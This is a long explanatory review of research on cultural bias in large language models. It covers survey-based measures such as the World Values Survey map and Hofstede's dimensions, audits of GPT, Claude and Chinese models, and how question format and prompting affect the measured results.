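# Cultural bias in large language models and how far it reaches into professional judgments

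## What would count as cultural bias in a language model?

A large language model is culturally biased if its outputs are systematically closer to the views, norms or rules of some societies than to those of others. Large language models are programs that take in text and produce text in reply, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to plan lessons, screen job applications and look up medical or legal questions, in countries with different views on matters such as how much respect a pupil owes a teacher or whether divorce is acceptable.

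Researchers use the term cultural alignment for how closely a model's answers match those of a given population. The worry about bias in this sense is that one model serves people from many populations, but its answers resemble those of only some of them. A biased model's answers aren't necessarily wrong, since many questions about values have no correct answer.

### How developers train a model

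Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. It learns patterns of opinion from this text along with patterns of grammar, without anyone entering the opinions of Finns or Jordanians by hand.

In the second stage, people compare or score sample answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers they preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is one form of "post-training", the refinement of a model after its initial training. The heise online news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers an international scientific assessment, describes progress in AI as increasingly concentrated in post-training. A cultural lean could enter at either stage, because some societies write far more of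 the training text than others and the people who score the answers have cultural backgrounds of their own.

### Measuring a culture by survey

To show that a model leans towards a society, a researcher needs an independent record of what that society thinks, usually a survey. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, academics have run the survey in waves since 1981, in more than 120 countries, and began the eighth wave in January 2024. The European Values Study reports in *New dataset versions* that its joint data with the WVS for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions. Answers to ten of the questions, including one on whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad, determine where countries sit on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a two-axis chart. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT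 models against this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*.

The other common yardstick comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. While working at IBM between 1967 and 1973 he gathered data from over 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions, according to *Hofstede's cultural attitudes research cultural dimensions*, a short summary of his work. He and later collaborators arrived at six dimensions, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, which Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* sets out:

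- power distance: how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal
- individualism: how far people feel independent of larger groups
- masculinity: how far a society expects men to be tough and keeps gender roles apart
- uncertainty avoidance: how much anxiety the unknown causes
- long-term orientation: whether people see the world as changing, so that they must prepare for the future
- indulgence: whether people think it good to follow their impulses

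Hofstede warns that country scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Researchers now also give his standard 24-question questionnaire to language models.

A third borrowing from social science is the term WEIRD, which stands for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reviewed comparative studies of topics ranging from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning. They found that people from WEIRD societies were often outliers, although psychologists had based many general claims on them. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) applies the term to language models because internet text tends to reflect the same societies. The label is convenient but coarse, since it groups the United States with Finland.

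### Default answers and country prompting

A model's default answer to a survey question is the one it gives when the prompt names no country or culture. To get default answers, Tao and colleagues told each GPT model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, and they varied the phrase ("typical person", "world citizen") in case the wording mattered. They then used country prompting, in which they told the model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country and asked again. Steerability is how far such a prompt can move the answers towards those of the group it names.

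A model's default answers matter most to ordinary users, who seldom mention where they live. Answers given when the prompt names a country matter to anyone who wants a model to stand in for that country's people. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. In the same study, GPT-4o's default answers were very close to Finns' survey answers, but moved well away from them once the prompt named Finland.

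Researchers also disagree about what country prompting measures. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) objects that naming a nationality in the prompt mixes up what a model has learned about a culture with the values the model itself expresses. An actor can play a Finn convincingly without holding Finnish views. The objection hardly matters to someone who only wants an accurate portrait of Finns, but it matters for claims about the model's own leanings.

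### Level error, compression and rank correlation

Suppose a survey in four countries measures the share of adults who agree that employees should openly question a manager's decision. A researcher asks two models, under country prompting, to estimate the same shares. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
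| Survey | 40% | 44% | 48% | 52% | 46% |
| Model X | 74% | 75% | 76% | 77% | 75.5% |
| Model Y | 48% | 47% | 45% | 44% | 46% |

Level error is the gap between a model's average answer and the average answer of the people it is meant to represent. Model X's level error is 34 points in Country A and 25 in Country D, and it averages 29.5 across the four countries. Model Y's level error is at most 8 points in any country and averages 5.5.

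Compression means that differences between countries are smaller in the model's answers than among real people. Both models compress. The survey shares span 12 points from lowest to highest, while Model X's answers span 3 points and Model Y's span 4.

Rank correlation measures how closely the model's order of the countries matches the survey's, ignoring the size of the gaps. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's places in the two orders. Model X puts every country in the right place, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1. Model Y reverses the order, so the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and the correlation is −1.

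Both models are biased, but in different senses. Model X greatly overstates how bold people in every country are towards managers, and its answers are closer to the views of Country D than to those of Country A. Model Y gets the general level right but would mislead anyone comparing the countries, because it presents the most deferential population as the least deferential. Model Y is therefore better for estimating how many people in Country B agree, while Model X is better for identifying where agreement is highest.

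Model X's error is also easier to correct. Subtracting 29.5 from each of its answers reduces the mean error to 3 points, below Model Y's, but only someone who already has survey results could know how much to subtract.

Estimates close to each country's average are also weak evidence on their own. A program that answered 46% for every country would have a mean error of 4 points, lower than either model's, but its answers would contain no information about how the four countries differ. Real models show milder versions of both faults. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with teacher surveys. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ordered countries well on the benefits of AI but missed their averages, while a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to the averages on risks but matched the order of countries only weakly.

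### What a country average leaves out

All of these measures use a country's average as a crude substitute for its culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a review of the field, found that none of the papers it covered tried to define culture explicitly and that they used proxies instead. Country is a convenient proxy because survey data are already sorted by country, but national averages merge city and countryside, old and young, and majority and minority into one score, a limitation *EvalMORAAL* (2025) acknowledges in its own method.

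Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's first four dimensions and split the variation in values into a part between countries and a part within them. Between 16 and 21 per cent of the variation lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. The data points were sample averages, so variation among individuals is probably greater still. The result covers only the kind of values Hofstede measured, and they accept that country may be the best grouping for language or customs.

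Models may also understate how much people within a country disagree. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared agreement among ten models with agreement among people in ten countries. On corruption, the models' shared answer matched the people's on at least 80 per cent of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. On happiness, the models agreed less than the people did, especially in countries with little ethnic diversity, so whether models understate disagreement depends on the subject.

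In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers. The details improved the match with people's real answers for five of the models. In those five, though, between 55 and 83 per cent of the simulated people were closer to the middle of their demographic group than the real person was, compared with about 50 per cent when the researchers replaced the simulated person with another real member of the group. Some of this is unavoidable, because the best guess about a stranger known only by age and job is near the middle. But a model's good score for a group is little evidence that it represents individual members accurately.

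Some researchers ask people to describe their culture in their own words instead of using fixed survey questions. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) draws on open-ended answers from 5,629 participants in 13 countries. Such answers come closer to what people care about, but they are harder to compare with a model's output than ratings on a scale.

### Three meanings of professional judgment

Country averages hide differences between occupations. Taras and colleagues found that seven broad occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, much more than country did, although country accounted for more of the variation in masculinity. They suggest that a lawyer in Shanghai may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Manhattan than to those of a builder a few blocks away. Members of a profession may therefore share views that a national survey misses.

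An auditing standard defines professional judgment as applying relevant training, knowledge and experience, within the profession's standards, to decide what the circumstances call for. The accountancy body ICAEW uses this definition in *Documenting significant professional judgements in an ISA UK audit* and compares the auditor with a doctor, who could not choose a treatment without training and practice. The definition also fits a teacher's mark or a lawyer's advice. With language models, though, "professional judgment" covers three different tasks.

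Someone might ask a model how worried Portuguese teachers are about pupils handing in essays that a chatbot partly wrote. The model would then be reporting what members of a profession think, and its answer should be checked against a representative survey of those teachers. Level error, compression and rank correlation all apply to this comparison.

If someone instead asks what mark the essay deserves, the model makes the teacher's assessment itself, and no opinion survey contains the answer. A researcher can compare the model's marks with those of experienced examiners, or change one cultural feature of the work and see whether the mark changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) applied the second method to hiring in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with instructions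 to keep the content the same, and then asked models which version they preferred. A consistent preference for one tone would be cultural bias in the assessment if the rewriting changed nothing else important.

The teacher might instead ask what the examination rules require in such a case. The model then has to apply Portugal's rules, which are written down, so its answer is either correct or incorrect. Bias here means giving an answer that would be correct in another country. Averaging two countries' rules doesn't help, because neither country uses the result.

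### Why agreement on values need not carry over

Much of the evidence on cultural bias concerns abstract values such as religion, authority and trust. Applying it to professional questions assumes that alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment on others. Khan and colleagues call this assumption extrapolability and dispute it, pointing out that even among people, cultural dimensions are only partly correlated. The five GPT models that Tao and colleagues placed on the cultural map consistently leaned towards self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity, but varied a good deal on the axis from traditional to secular values.

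National values are also an unreliable guide to professional opinion. McSweeney (2013) discusses the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring the features of a smaller group, such as an occupation, from those of its nation. Teachers' views of a classroom tool depend on their training, their workload and what their ministry has told them, so they can differ between countries with similar values. In the 2026 comparison with teacher surveys, teachers in the United States and Australia saw considerable benefit in AI, while teachers in most Nordic countries saw much less. A model close to both regions on general values could not match both sets of teachers with one default answer.

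When a model makes an assessment itself, its answers to a values questionnaire may not predict its judgments. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys correlate with their behaviour, but caution against assuming the same of language models. A model might favour equality in every survey answer and still mark down an essay for its deferential tone, or do the opposite.

Applying rules depends on values least of all, because it mostly requires knowing the right facts and recognising which country's facts apply. A model whose answers on family and religion matched Portugal's exactly could still give a Portuguese teacher the Brazilian regulation, since the two countries share a language, while a model with Scandinavian values could give the correct regulation.

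## Whose values do models express when they are asked directly?

Much of the research on this question builds on an audit by Tao and colleagues, who asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions behind the cultural map. The 2024 version of the study compares the models' default answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The models answered most like people in Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries, and least like people in the countries the map labels African-Islamic.

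### The ten questions

Eight of the questions are about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indices, one of the goals people want their country to put first and one of the qualities they want children to learn.

Each prompt listed the permitted answers and told the model to reply without giving reasons. For happiness, the scale ran from 1 ("very happy") to 4 ("not at all happy"). The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Repeating a prompt at that setting gives nearly the same answer every time, so they instead worded the description of the respondent in ten different ways. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the rest.

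The human data came from 393,536 survey responses in 112 countries between 2005 and 2022. The analysis then excluded Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one question. All five have Muslim majorities, so the comparison has gaps in the part of the map where the models' answers fitted worst.

### From ten answers to a point on the map

The first step is to standardise each answer, which means expressing it as a distance from the average human answer:

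z = (answer − human mean) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Suppose people rate the justifiability of abortion at 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 (these figures are invented). A model that answers 10 gets a z of 2, so its answer is two standard deviations more permissive than the average person's.

The ten standardised answers then go into two weighted sums. The weights come from a principal component analysis of the human answers, a technique that looks for the combinations of questions that account for most of the differences between people. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the two axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them. The first sum (PC1) runs from survival to self-expression values and the second (PC2) from traditional to secular values. A rescaling puts both into the units of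 the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A respondent who gave exactly the average answer to every question would score zero on both sums and land at (0.38, −0.01).

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, and a model's position is the average over the ten wordings. Tao and colleagues measure cultural bias as the Euclidean distance between the two, which is the length of the straight line from the model (m) to the country (c):

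d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

A model at (2, 1) would be 5 units from a country at (−1, −3), because they are 3 units apart on one axis and 4 on the other. By comparison, GPT-4o was about 1.57 units from Uruguay.

This distance is a level error in two dimensions, which makes it easy to chart, but the two axes account for only 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers. A model can therefore be close to a country on the map while its answers to several of the ten questions differ from those of the country's people.

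### Default answers of the GPT models

| Model | Nearest countries | Farthest countries | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04, Ghana 4.99 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17, Tunisia 4.11 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22, Tunisia 4.16 | 2.71 |
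| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00, Ghana 3.95 | 2.42 |

GPT-4o's default answers were about twenty times as far from Jordan's as from Finland's. GPT-3, the oldest of the five models, had an average distance of 2.39, so the default answers had not moved closer to the world's countries on average over four years of new releases.

All five models leaned towards self-expression values, which include environmental protection, gender equality and tolerance. On the traditional-secular axis, Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average. The description of GPT-4-turbo is hard to reconcile with the distances, because both it and GPT-4o lay within half a unit of the Netherlands and so can't have been far from each other. Still, the models seem to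 have shown no trend over time on this axis.

OpenAI has since replaced all five models. The audit also tested only OpenAI's models, using only English prompts, so it left open whether other developers' models had the same lean.

### Newer models and other developers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the audit with twelve models from American, European and Chinese developers, including AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers. Ten fell on the self-expression side of the map. The other two have no position on it because they refused some questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT gave none on national pride.

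The models were spread across the traditional-secular axis, as the GPT models had been, with four on the traditional side and six on the secular side. Their agreement about self-expression comes partly from identical extreme answers. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini all gave the maximum of 10.

The coordinates in this study are not comparable with the earlier ones because Nguyen and Ahmad calculated their axes from the averages of 88 countries instead of from individuals' answers. Country averages differ less than individuals do, so the same answer from a model lands farther from the centre. On their map, GPT-4o stood at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model they tested, at (1.28, 0.39). The newer model leaned the same way but less strongly, although the 2.4-unit gap is no larger than the largest shift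 the researchers produced by changing a prompt's tone.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The researchers used the European Social Survey instead of the World Values Survey, partly because the latter's questions and published results were probably in the models' training data. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, without being told to adopt a persona, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its response. They then compared these responses with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

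Their alignment score for one person and one question is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the model's, divided by the number of answer options. If a person picks 2 on a five-point scale and the model picks 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaged over questions and models, alignment was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored high, while some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low.

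The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, a little under half a step on a five-point scale. That is modest, but larger than the gap between any two groups that Wightman and colleagues compared by income, education, religion or another social characteristic. When they reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix, the differences between countries barely shrank.

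A model's overall score in this study needs more careful interpretation. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.745 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. But Claude Opus 4.7 often chose the midpoint of the scale, which can raise its score because the midpoint is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer.

No comparable test appears to have come out yet for models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but is mainly about how prompt framing changes the answers. In *The Missing Sentence*, an informal trial run two days after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the blogger pakesmichael asked five models in Chinese whether a 28-year-old should obey her parents. Kimi K3 was the only one that never replied with some version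 of "it's your life". One question about advice is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the newest models lean the same way as the older ones.

### Answers near the middle of Hofstede's scales

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five American and five Chinese models with Hofstede's 24-question survey rather than the cultural map. The researchers told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, and asked the questions in 20 languages. Because every prompt named a country, the results show how the models answer for a named country, not how they answer by default.

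On nearly all of Hofstede's six dimensions, the models' scores for all 20 countries lay close together near the middle of the scale, whereas the real scores spread widely. Raw accuracy is therefore misleading. India had the smallest gap between the models' scores and the real ones, but only because its real scores are close to the global average.

Sukiennik and colleagues therefore ranked countries by what they call the deviation ratio:

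deviation ratio = (the country's distance from the global average) / (the models' distance from the country's real scores)

A higher ratio means a better match. The United States came first with 1.99, compared with 1.13 for Germany and 1.03 for Japan. China scored 0.87, Egypt 0.80, Portugal 0.62 and Bangladesh 0.59, the lowest ratio.

A program that gave the global average for every country would score exactly 1 under this formula, because the two distances would be equal. The models scored below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, so for most countries they did worse than a program that uses no country-specific information.

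Some of the models' poor results may come from the measure used. If their answers were all too high or too low by the same amount, every gap would grow, although comparisons between countries would be unaffected. But a constant shift could not explain the bunching, or why the models did so much better for the United States than for any other country. The ranking suggests that the models could imitate Americans better than other people.

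### Does the developer's country matter?

Sukiennik and colleagues found that, in both English and Chinese, Chinese models matched the values of the United States better than they matched those of China, and better than American models matched those of the United States. This is evidence against the idea that models absorb the values of the place where they were made.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, studied the default answers of ten American and ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, to two questionnaires. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, uses 36 statements to measure concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The second contained 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified.

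To compare a model with a person, the researchers first removed each one's general tendency to give high or low ratings. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of answers, which is 1 when the patterns are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared Chinese people's answers with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans' answers with the models' answers in English, so the results are not simply an effect of asking in English.

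The models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese people was 0.30 lower than to Americans, and this difference was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin had no detectable effect. Five models, some American and some Chinese, are missing from the World Values Survey comparison because they refused certain questions, such as the one on abortion.

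The moral questionnaire is slightly biased toward American answers, since even the average answers of the Chinese participants were a little closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other individual Chinese participants. But Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned much further toward the American answers than the Chinese averages did.

Kan, He and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in their four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. They report that Western models consistently put individualistic values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. They attribute the difference to both stages of training and recommend developing models that reflect local values.

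Both findings can be true because Kan and colleagues compare models with each other, while Haslett and colleagues compare models with people. A Chinese model's answers could favor harmony more than an American model's and still be closer to an American person's answers than to a Chinese person's. If so, developing a model domestically is not enough to make it reflect the population's views. The models also don't differ on every value. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all gave high priority to benevolence and to universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone.

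Models from the same country can also differ greatly. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty American, Chinese, European and Russian models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options at opposite ends of one of the cultural map's axes. The scenarios cast the model in different roles, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour. In every role, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for both secular and self-expression values, while GPT-5, also American, ranked in the bottom quarter for self-expression.

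In the same study, models overall chose the secular or self-expression option 76 per cent of the time in scenarios about family, but only 58 per cent of the time in scenarios about work. This may mean that models are less liberal on professional questions than on family ones. But no people answered the scenarios for comparison, so the work scenarios may simply be ones in which most people would choose the more conventional option.

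### Is "Western" the right name?

"Western" is too broad a term for where the models' answers fit best. None of the nearest neighbours in the table above is the United States, although an American company built the models, and the three countries nearest to GPT-3.5-turbo are all Scandinavian. Wightman and colleagues found large differences within Europe, again with Sweden at the top. Haslett and colleagues' finding that models resemble Americans more than Chinese people is compatible with this, because their study compared only those two countries and a model with Swedish views would probably have given the same result.

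"Northern European" describes the results of these studies better, but it doesn't fit those of others. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey. Regardless of their origin, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues also found a bias towards WEIRD populations, but the models represented East Asia and Russia relatively well too, and wealth stood out among the five WEIRD traits. Because the pattern includes Japan but not Bulgaria, a geographical label hardly fits it.

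Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. When Haslett and colleagues removed questions one at a time to see which ones made the models look American, those on homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment were among the most important. The models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese people were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from care, meaning concern about harm to others, which both the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese participants did.

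The models' lean is therefore mostly socially liberal. Their answers resemble those of northern Europeans on surveys that ask a lot about sexuality, religion and authority, because northern Europeans hold liberal views on those subjects. Two of the ten questions behind the cultural map are about homosexuality and abortion. These results give little reason to expect the same resemblance on subjects where liberal and conservative societies don't differ, or where Swedes and Finns disagree with each other.

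The lean also favours some people within a country over others. Wightman and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of richer and better educated Europeans, and to those of Protestants than to those of Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians. They suggest that questions on gender equality and same-sex couples may explain part of the religious difference, because most models either refuse to answer them or answer in favour of equal rights.

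## Are the measured biases real or produced by the test?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice can depend on how the options are laid out as well as on what they mean. Khan and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on such evidence. They tested three assumptions behind it:

- stability: a model gives much the same answers when only the format changes
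- extrapolability: closeness to a culture on some issues predicts closeness on others
- steerability: a prompt can make a model answer as people in a named country would

They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all since superseded, and concluded that none of the three assumptions holds in general.

### Changing the format of a question

For the first test of stability, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions with four-point scales from a collection of international opinion surveys, with results from 15 countries. They varied the format of each question without changing its meaning, listing the options in one order and then in reverse, and asking for either the number of the chosen option or its full text.

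When answers are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, one step on a four-point question is 0.333. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Two researchers could therefore match the same model with different countries just because one of them listed the options in reverse order.

The order of options affects people too, but Khan and colleagues did not measure by how much. Their result shows that format effects are large compared with differences between countries, but it doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. The 0.114 is also a single figure for all 180 questions. Countries differ far more on some subjects, such as homosexuality, and a format effect of that size would not hide the difference.

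Some format changes affect models' answers much more than others. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of change on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that drew the model's most common answer, so a model that answers eight of ten versions alike scores 0.8. Consistency was 0.913 when the instructions were reworded, but only 0.407 when the answer options were reordered. Under reordering, opinion questions scored 0.328 and factual ones 0.485. The factual figure is surprisingly low, since a model that knows an answer should find it anywhere in the list, so I would not rely on the exact values.

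Tao and colleagues varied the wording of their audit by describing the respondent in ten ways, and models tolerate changes of wording fairly well. They did not test whether the order of the answer options affected the results, which is a more serious problem.

At least some of the order effect is consistent. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in every group the models favoured options later in the list. Researchers can balance out this kind of error by reversing the scale for half the answers. However, a model that always picks the last option will then average out at the midpoint, which looks like a moderate opinion even though its answers depend only on the order of the options.

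### Rating cover letters

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences when the models made a decision, using the rewritten cover letters described earlier. They drew 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions from a set of 813 letters for technology jobs. The five models then rated the resulting 600 pairs of contrasting versions.

The researchers varied the instructions in four ways. They asked the model to rate the two letters against each other or separately, and used scales with four, five or six points. They told it to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Some versions also asked for two or three sentences of reasons.

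| Dimension | Together or separately | Length of scale | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

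Larger numbers mean bigger changes in the ratings, and an asterisk marks effects that chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. The two outer columns measure the difference between two versions, while the two middle columns measure the spread among three, so comparisons work best within a column.

Asking for reasons had the largest effects, especially on long-term orientation. Extra thinking may not be the cause, because the answer template put the rating before the reasons. The effect of role is also open to doubt, because only the hiring manager was described as working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A model that preferred a forward-looking letter in that role would be responding sensibly to the description.

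Asking for reasons or using a longer scale should not change which cultural style a model prefers, but on several dimensions these changes altered the ratings. Results from a single version of the instructions therefore can't establish that a model favours, say, individualist applicants. Ratings on power distance, however, hardly moved under any of the changes.

### From one issue to another

The test of extrapolability used Hofstede's questionnaire. Khan and colleagues randomly divided 65 countries among the five models and told each model to answer as a typical person from each of its countries. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar scores, first on all six dimensions and then on every smaller combination of them. If a country's score on one dimension predicted its scores on the others, groups based on one or two dimensions would resemble the groups based on all six.

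The resemblance was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups, only when most dimensions were included. Even that rise is weak evidence of prediction, because groups based on five dimensions use most of the same data as groups based on six.

Real survey scores show the same pattern, so it is not unique to models. A country's position on one dimension is a poor predictor of its position on the others, and a model that resembles Finns on one subject may easily resemble another population on the next.

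Pothugunta and Lalor provide more direct evidence, because the match between their models' shared answers and people's answers varied widely by subject. In the five more ethnically diverse countries of the ten they studied, the match was 100 per cent on religious values, 25 per cent on migration and 24 per cent on political culture. In the other five, it ranged from 88 per cent on corruption to 32 per cent on economic values.

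Perceptions of science and technology are the closest of the twelve subjects to teachers' views of AI. On that subject, the match was only 36 per cent in the first group of countries and 48 per cent in the second, even though the models agreed with one another more than people did. Some of the variation between subjects may come from the questions, since two answers are more likely to match when there are few options. But the match varies so widely that a good match on religion is almost no evidence of a good match on technology.

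### Answering as someone from a named country

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues went back to the 180 opinion questions and told the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They then calculated:

ratio = (average distance between models' and people's answers) / (average distance between the answers of people in different countries)

A ratio above 1 means people from another country are, on average, a better guide to a population than a model is. With a standard prompt, the ratio was 6.14. The researchers then gave software half of the questions with the human answers and used it to search for better instructions and examples. That reduced the ratio to 1.94, and to 1.38 for the best single model.

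The 6.14 figure is hard to accept as it stands. If 0.114 is the typical gap between two countries, 6.14 times that is 0.70 of the scale, or more than two steps on a four-point question. When a country's average is near the middle of the scale, no answer can be that far from it. Ordinary disagreement could hardly produce such a large figure, but models that misread the direction of the scale might.

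The 1.94 figure is more believable, since by the same calculation it amounts to about two thirds of a step. Part of that gap may exist because a model has to pick one option, while a country's average can fall between two. The result is still evidence against using these models to represent national populations, and the drop from 6.14 to 1.94 shows how much the measured gap depends on the prompt.

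### Adding a neutral option

In a final case study, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Utility Engineering* calculated this ratio from the model's choices between pairs of outcomes, with no option to express indifference.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" every time.

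Mazeika and colleagues took precautions against format effects. They asked each question with the options in both orders, ten times per order, and averaged the results. They argue that a model that always picks "A" is expressing indifference, and averaging turns its answers into an even split. GPT-4o's preferences across a broad set of outcomes also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the layout or the option labels.

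The two results are compatible. GPT-4o may break ties in a consistent way that has no effect when it can call a tie. If so, "it values Japanese lives ten times as highly" poorly describes its behaviour. The tie-breaking could still matter in tasks that don't allow ties, such as ranking job applicants.

No single test format always gives the fairest result. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found that models matched cultures better when they did not have to pick from a list. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared six models with European Americans and Latin Americans. In that study, a forced choice improved the match on how much emotion people express overall, but did not correct the balance between emotions that bind people together and those that set them apart.

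### Which claims survive

The main reply to all this is that noise should cancel out over many wordings and many models, and that a common direction remains when it does. Nguyen and Ahmad provide the best test, because they measured the noise and the lean in the same twelve models. For each model and question they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

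In 49 of 117 cases, the noise was larger than the differences between models. Yet all ten models that the researchers could place on the cultural map fell on its self-expression side. When the researchers made the prompt friendlier or more combative, the models on average moved further in that direction.

These findings are compatible because the ratio compares models with one another, not with people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every model rates the justifiability of homosexuality at 9 or 10, and each model's rating varies by half a point between prompts. That variation would make the models hard to tell apart, but they would all still be far from a society whose average is 2.

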